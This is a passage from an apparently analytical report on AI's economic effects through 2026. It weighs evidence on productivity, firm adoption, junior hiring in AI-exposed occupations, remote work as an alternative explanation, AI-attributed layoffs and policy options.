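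Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. At that elasticity, if software depends equally on writing code and on human work such as testing and deciding what to build, a 180% increase in code alone raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase in code would raise output by 79%, and output could keep growing without limit as code increased.

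*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which accompanies a study of 160,000 programmers, reports that AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions (small units of a program) in the United States, but that programmers' output rose by only 3.6%.

All these studies cover programmers, whose work AI does unusually well. A bottleneck that limits programmers probably limits lawyers and nurses at least as much, since few other jobs have automatic checks as good as those for software.

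### How many firms benefit

Surveys of companies show that AI use is spreading faster than profit from it. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37% of organisations reported any effect of AI on their earnings, the same as a year earlier. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% over the same year. The 37% could include firms where the effect is tiny. It is also based on respondents' opinions, and METR's programmers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

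The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by six points a year, half of firms would use AI by about spring 2031. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so this could happen sooner. But a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, so the economic effect could lag well behind adoption. Stanford's *AI Index* gives a much higher figure, 78% of organisations, partly because most American firms are very small and a consultancy's survey reaches few of them.

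### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that such delays are what people should expect. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In their account, researchers invent methods, companies turn these into products, people start to use the products, and organisations then change how they work. Faster progress in the first stage doesn't speed up the last one much. Factory owners gained little by swapping steam engines for electric motors until they redesigned the buildings and the work. Firms also have to discover by trial and error where AI is reliable, and hospitals or banks will be slow to hand over decisions when mistakes are serious. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

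This fits most of the evidence from 2026, including the flat 37% and the gap between code and releases. It also explains why the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues can expect both impressive AI and ordinary growth.

The strongest reply to the argument that adoption will be slow is that AI could speed up research at the companies that build it, so models would improve even if no hospital or bank changed anything. Better models might then be easier to adopt. Factories had to be rebuilt around the electric motor, but a system that could read a firm's documents, ask colleagues questions and learn from its mistakes could fit into a job much as a new employee does. The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, although economists dispute the cause. There is little evidence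 so far that better models are easier to adopt, because today's agents still lack the context that employees have.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that AI research has bottlenecks too. Experiments take time and computing power, and people still choose most of the directions. The company that He and colleagues studied offers some support to both sides. Reviewers became the bottleneck, as people who expect slow diffusion would predict, but within months the company had handed much of the reviewers' work to AI. However, a software company with an unlimited AI budget is about the easiest place to make such a change, and nobody yet knows what harm the missing human reviews will do.

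Narayanan and Kapoor's view is the safer guide to national growth over the next few years, because even doubling software output would raise GDP only slightly. The reply matters more for the 2030s. If it is right, the first sign would be faster progress at the AI companies, years before GDP growth looks unusual.

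## What do the reports imply for jobs?

The slow adoption that holds back growth can also keep people in jobs that machines are able to do. American payroll records up to June 2026 show no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But they show fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do the most, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. Some company leaders have predicted far larger losses than anyone has measured.

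### From a task to a job

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Automation happens when an employer hands some of those tasks to AI. Displacement happens when people lose their jobs, or don't get hired, as a result.

Medical coders, who turn patient records into the standard codes hospitals use for billing, show the difference. Suppose a hospital's ten coders work a total of 400 hours a week. They spend half their time on simple records, 30% on complicated ones, and 20% on questions to doctors and disputes with insurers.

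- AI could code the simple records and speed up the complicated ones, so exposure is 80%.
- The hospital hands over only the simple records, which is 50% of the work, and its coders spend 50 hours a week checking the results.
- The old workload now takes 250 hours, or just over six coders. If the number of records stays the same, the hospital needs almost four fewer people. If cheaper coding leads it to take on 60% more records, it needs all ten.

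The same 80% exposure is therefore consistent with losing four jobs or none. The four jobs could also disappear without a layoff. If two coders leave each year and the hospital doesn't replace them, it goes from ten coders to six in two years. In that case, the people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired.

*Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a RAND doctoral dissertation, includes interviews about medical coding with coders, hospital leaders and AI vendors. AI takes over the simpler records that new coders used to learn on, so hospitals may need more expertise while training fewer people to acquire it.

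The outlook for junior staff in banks is similarly uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) notes that when drafting and basic analysis become faster, a firm can shrink its junior teams, or keep them the same size and do more or deeper work. AI may also help beginners most. In a large study of customer-support staff, novices gained much more from an AI assistant than experienced workers did.

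Employment can also change by very different amounts in similar occupations. IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor that cites the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that the number of American programmers fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of software developers, whose work involves more design, fell by 0.3%. Some employers may have just changed job titles, so the real difference could be smaller.

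*Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, thinks about ten people with AI could now handle much of the analytical work of a council that had roughly 35 staff. He was not proposing to cut 25 jobs. The staff also handled meetings, testimony and persuasion, which are less exposed to AI than analysis and writing. Casey Mulligan, another economist who worked there, says that AI tools he built in two federal offices increased the demand for economists.

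### Planning for driverless trucks

Brooks uses truck drivers as his example of the harm hype does in the labour market. Social scientists worked on how to help drivers whom self-driving trucks would displace, but the trucks did not arrive when predicted. He is evidently referring to a 2023 study of alternative occupations for truck drivers, although the citation number in his chapter points to an AI textbook.

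The example shows that planners can trust a technical forecast too much. The research wasn't necessarily wasted, because a study of which jobs suit former drivers will still be useful if the trucks come later. A driver who acts on the wrong date has more to lose. Suppose retraining costs $50,000 in fees and lost pay, and losing the job unprepared costs $150,000. If retraining would prevent the whole loss, it pays when the chance of displacement is above one in three. A driver who believes a forecast of 50% will retrain, and will lose money on average if the true chance is 10%.

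Preparing too late can cost more. In the same example, a driver who dismisses every forecast as hype and then loses the job is $100,000 worse off than one who retrained. When forecasts are uncertain, cheaper preparation makes more sense. An evening course that costs $5,000 and would reduce the loss by $50,000 is worth taking if the chance of losing the job is above 10%.

AI Impacts' surveys asked when machines would be able to replace workers in four occupations. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 expected this to happen later for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons than respondents in 2016 had, and earlier only for AI researchers. In the 2023 forecast, the chance that machines could replace workers in all occupations reached 10% by 2037 and 50% in the next century.

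These dates concern when automation becomes feasible, not when jobs are lost, but the change since 2016 matters for planning. Public discussion of automation focused on drivers, while the first workers to show a possible effect of AI have been young office workers. Planners who had prepared for the predicted disruption would have been wrong about both the occupation and the date.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

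The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. The paper uses payroll records from ADP, which pays workers on behalf of employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

Researchers ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings made with OpenAI's GPT-4, and divided them into five groups. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

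The 19% gap with peers combines an 11% loss of jobs with growth elsewhere. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%, while employment grew in every older age group. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

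Measured the same way, the gap has grown from 15% to 19% in a year. Newspapers also quote 13% and 16% from earlier versions, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing 13% with 19% overstates the growth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in their sample than in national surveys, and the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the team's summary, traces most of the discrepancy with the surveys to education, health care and public administration.

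The hardest problem is how to account for education. Adjusting for the education each occupation requires cuts the estimated gap from about 18% to 9%, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name* (2026). Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, and the first estimate may have wrongly counted that harm as an effect of AI. Alternatively, language models may be good at exactly what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the team wants to measure. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

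Critics offered other causes from the start. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made expansion more expensive. Although Google sells AI, this explanation was reasonable in 2025. It is weaker now because the gap kept growing long after rates peaked.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Working from home has spread through many of the same occupations. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that it explains most of what other economists attribute to AI. They reason that managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners who work from home, so firms prefer to hire experienced workers. They cite a study of engineers in which those who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback.

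Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires recorded in résumés and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They scored each occupation for exposure to AI and suitability for remote work. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers were near the top of both and janitors near the bottom.

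Each score predicts the decline on its own. Moving from an occupation one standard deviation below the average to one that is one standard deviation above it (roughly, from construction carpenter to financial analyst on the remote-work scale) is associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler included both scores in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

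This method compares occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI, and the reverse. Occupations rank so similarly on the two measures that relatively few provide this contrast, and a poor measure of AI exposure could hide a real effect of AI. Lambert and Schindler simulated such errors and concluded that the measure would have to be implausibly bad to hide one. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

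The timing also supports doubts that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University (2026) describes a study in which the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

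Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap they found remains after they adjust for remote work. They also say that young workers in exposed occupations had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline can't just be the end of a boom. But they have become less certain about when any effect of AI began. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), in a February follow-up they put the start as late as 2024.

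Part of the dispute may come from what each team counted. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires, which can fall even if firms hire as many juniors as before. If a firm hires 50 juniors and 50 seniors one year, then 50 juniors and 61 seniors the next, its junior share falls from 50% to 45%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted employed young people. Their data also run to June 2026, whereas Lambert and Schindler's end in 2025, before the newest AI agents came into wide use. Remote work seems to me to explain much of the early decline in junior hiring, but AI could explain more of the growing gap since then.

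### Why other studies find nothing

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), by Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu of the University of California, Los Angeles, examines the summer of 2026, when AI might first have been common enough at work to affect a graduating class. It uses the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school.

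Unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so comparing June with March would always make the job market seem to have collapsed. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared summer with earlier summers. Unemployment did not jump in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The only hint of a pattern was higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

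This result is compatible with the payroll study, since a graduate who works in a shop because no bank is hiring analysts still counts as employed. If employment fell by 11% in the exposed occupations, grew by 10% in the others and fell by 2% overall, then about 57 of every 100 young workers in the payroll sample started in exposed occupations. By June 2026, the number in exposed occupations had fallen from 57 to about 51, and the number in other occupations had risen from 43 to about 47.

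The household survey also includes few people in such a narrow group, so a moderate increase could be hard to distinguish from sampling error. If graduates take jobs that people without degrees would have had, both groups suffer and comparing them shows little. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats rising unemployment in both groups as a sign that AI is not responsible, but this spillover could also explain the rise.

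The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, studies the whole workforce. Its earlier report, which a co-author summarised for Brookings, examined how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the jobs at greatest risk would have fallen, but the lab found broad stability. The October 2026 update found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes.

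A measure of all workers can miss an effect on young workers. If people under 26 held 8% of the jobs exposed to AI, an 11% fall in their employment would reduce total employment in those jobs by less than 1%.

| Study | Who it covers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22–25, payroll records to June 2026 | Same age, less exposed occupations | 19% gap in employment |
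| Lambert and Schindler | Junior hires in four countries, résumés and job ads to 2025 | Occupations with different exposure to AI and remote work | Remote work predicts the decline, AI mostly doesn't |
| Fairlie and Wu | American graduates aged 22–25, household survey, summer 2026 | Earlier summers, older graduates, young people without degrees | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Yale Budget Lab, as reported by EconoTimes | All American workers | Measures of AI use | No clear link |

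A larger claim appeared in November, when *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that America has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 700,000 decline is measured, but the 1.5 million estimate assumes that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the shortfall.

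### What company leaders predicted

The most quoted warning came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

The payroll study allows a rough check, although its young workers in exposed occupations are not quite the group Amodei meant. Their employment had fallen by 11% in a little over three and a half years, or about 3% a year. To reach half the 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on. Such a sharp acceleration is possible if agents keep improving as fast as they have, but there is no sign of it in the labour market yet. According to Digital Applied (2026), a March 2026 paper by Anthropic's own economists found no detectable rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers.

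Other leaders disagree with Amodei or have changed their minds. Fairlie and Wu cite an interview in which Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had expected more displacement by now. They also quote Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Each has a commercial interest in what he says. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. According to Fairlie and Wu's figures, that summer was not unusual for them.

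### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

Employers also announce layoffs that they attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of these between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million workers. The count includes cuts that may never happen and leaves out jobs that firms stop filling, which account for most of the effect the payroll study found.

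The reasons companies give for layoffs are also hard to trust. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings are too large to reflect changes in how useful AI was. A few large employers can produce them, and so can a change in what executives think investors want to hear. A company that says AI has made staff unnecessary sounds better managed than one that says it hired too many people or lost customers.

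The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes that accusation. Fairlie and Wu quote him as arguing that AI was not good enough before December 2025 to do the jobs that firms were cutting. If he is right, firms that blamed AI for earlier cuts gave a false reason. Subtracting Challenger's figure for January to October 2026 from Goldman's total leaves about 87,000 earlier cuts, about 42% of the total, though the two firms may count differently. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would prefer people not to blame AI for layoffs. His argument is too sweeping, since a chatbot could already answer routine customer questions in 2024. A better test would follow each firm after the cut to see whether it kept up its output with fewer people or hired again.

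SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 9% credited AI with a promotion, and 6% said they had a job that did not exist before AI. The study has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Three per cent is about 38 respondents. The same share of 160 million workers would mean nearly five million lost jobs, more than 20 times Goldman's count. Some difference is likely because many small firms cut jobs without announcing it, but workers may also blame AI for cuts that had other causes. Workers also can't report jobs that employers never advertised.

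### What governments can do with the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a report written for governments, calls the early evidence on employment mixed. It cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment, but also a study of one online freelance platform, where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found 24% more demand for machine-learning programmers. Clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, so effects may appear in freelance work years before they appear in payrolls.

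The right policy depends partly on the cause. Lambert and Schindler think that firms could solve the remote-work problem by learning to supervise and train beginners remotely, but that stronger measures would be necessary if AI were the main cause. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would spend the revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. More care workers would be useful even if AI displaced nobody, so this proposal depends less on predicting when AI will displace workers than a retraining scheme does.

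Governments that wait for overall unemployment to rise could act too late for young workers. The former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm has asked where senior staff will come from if junior jobs disappear. If an occupation takes five years to learn and employers hire half as many beginners from 2026 to 2028, it will be short of experienced people from 2031 to 2033. Hiring more beginners in 2031 would not fix that shortage, even if employers had cut hiring because of a forecast about AI that turned out to be wrong.
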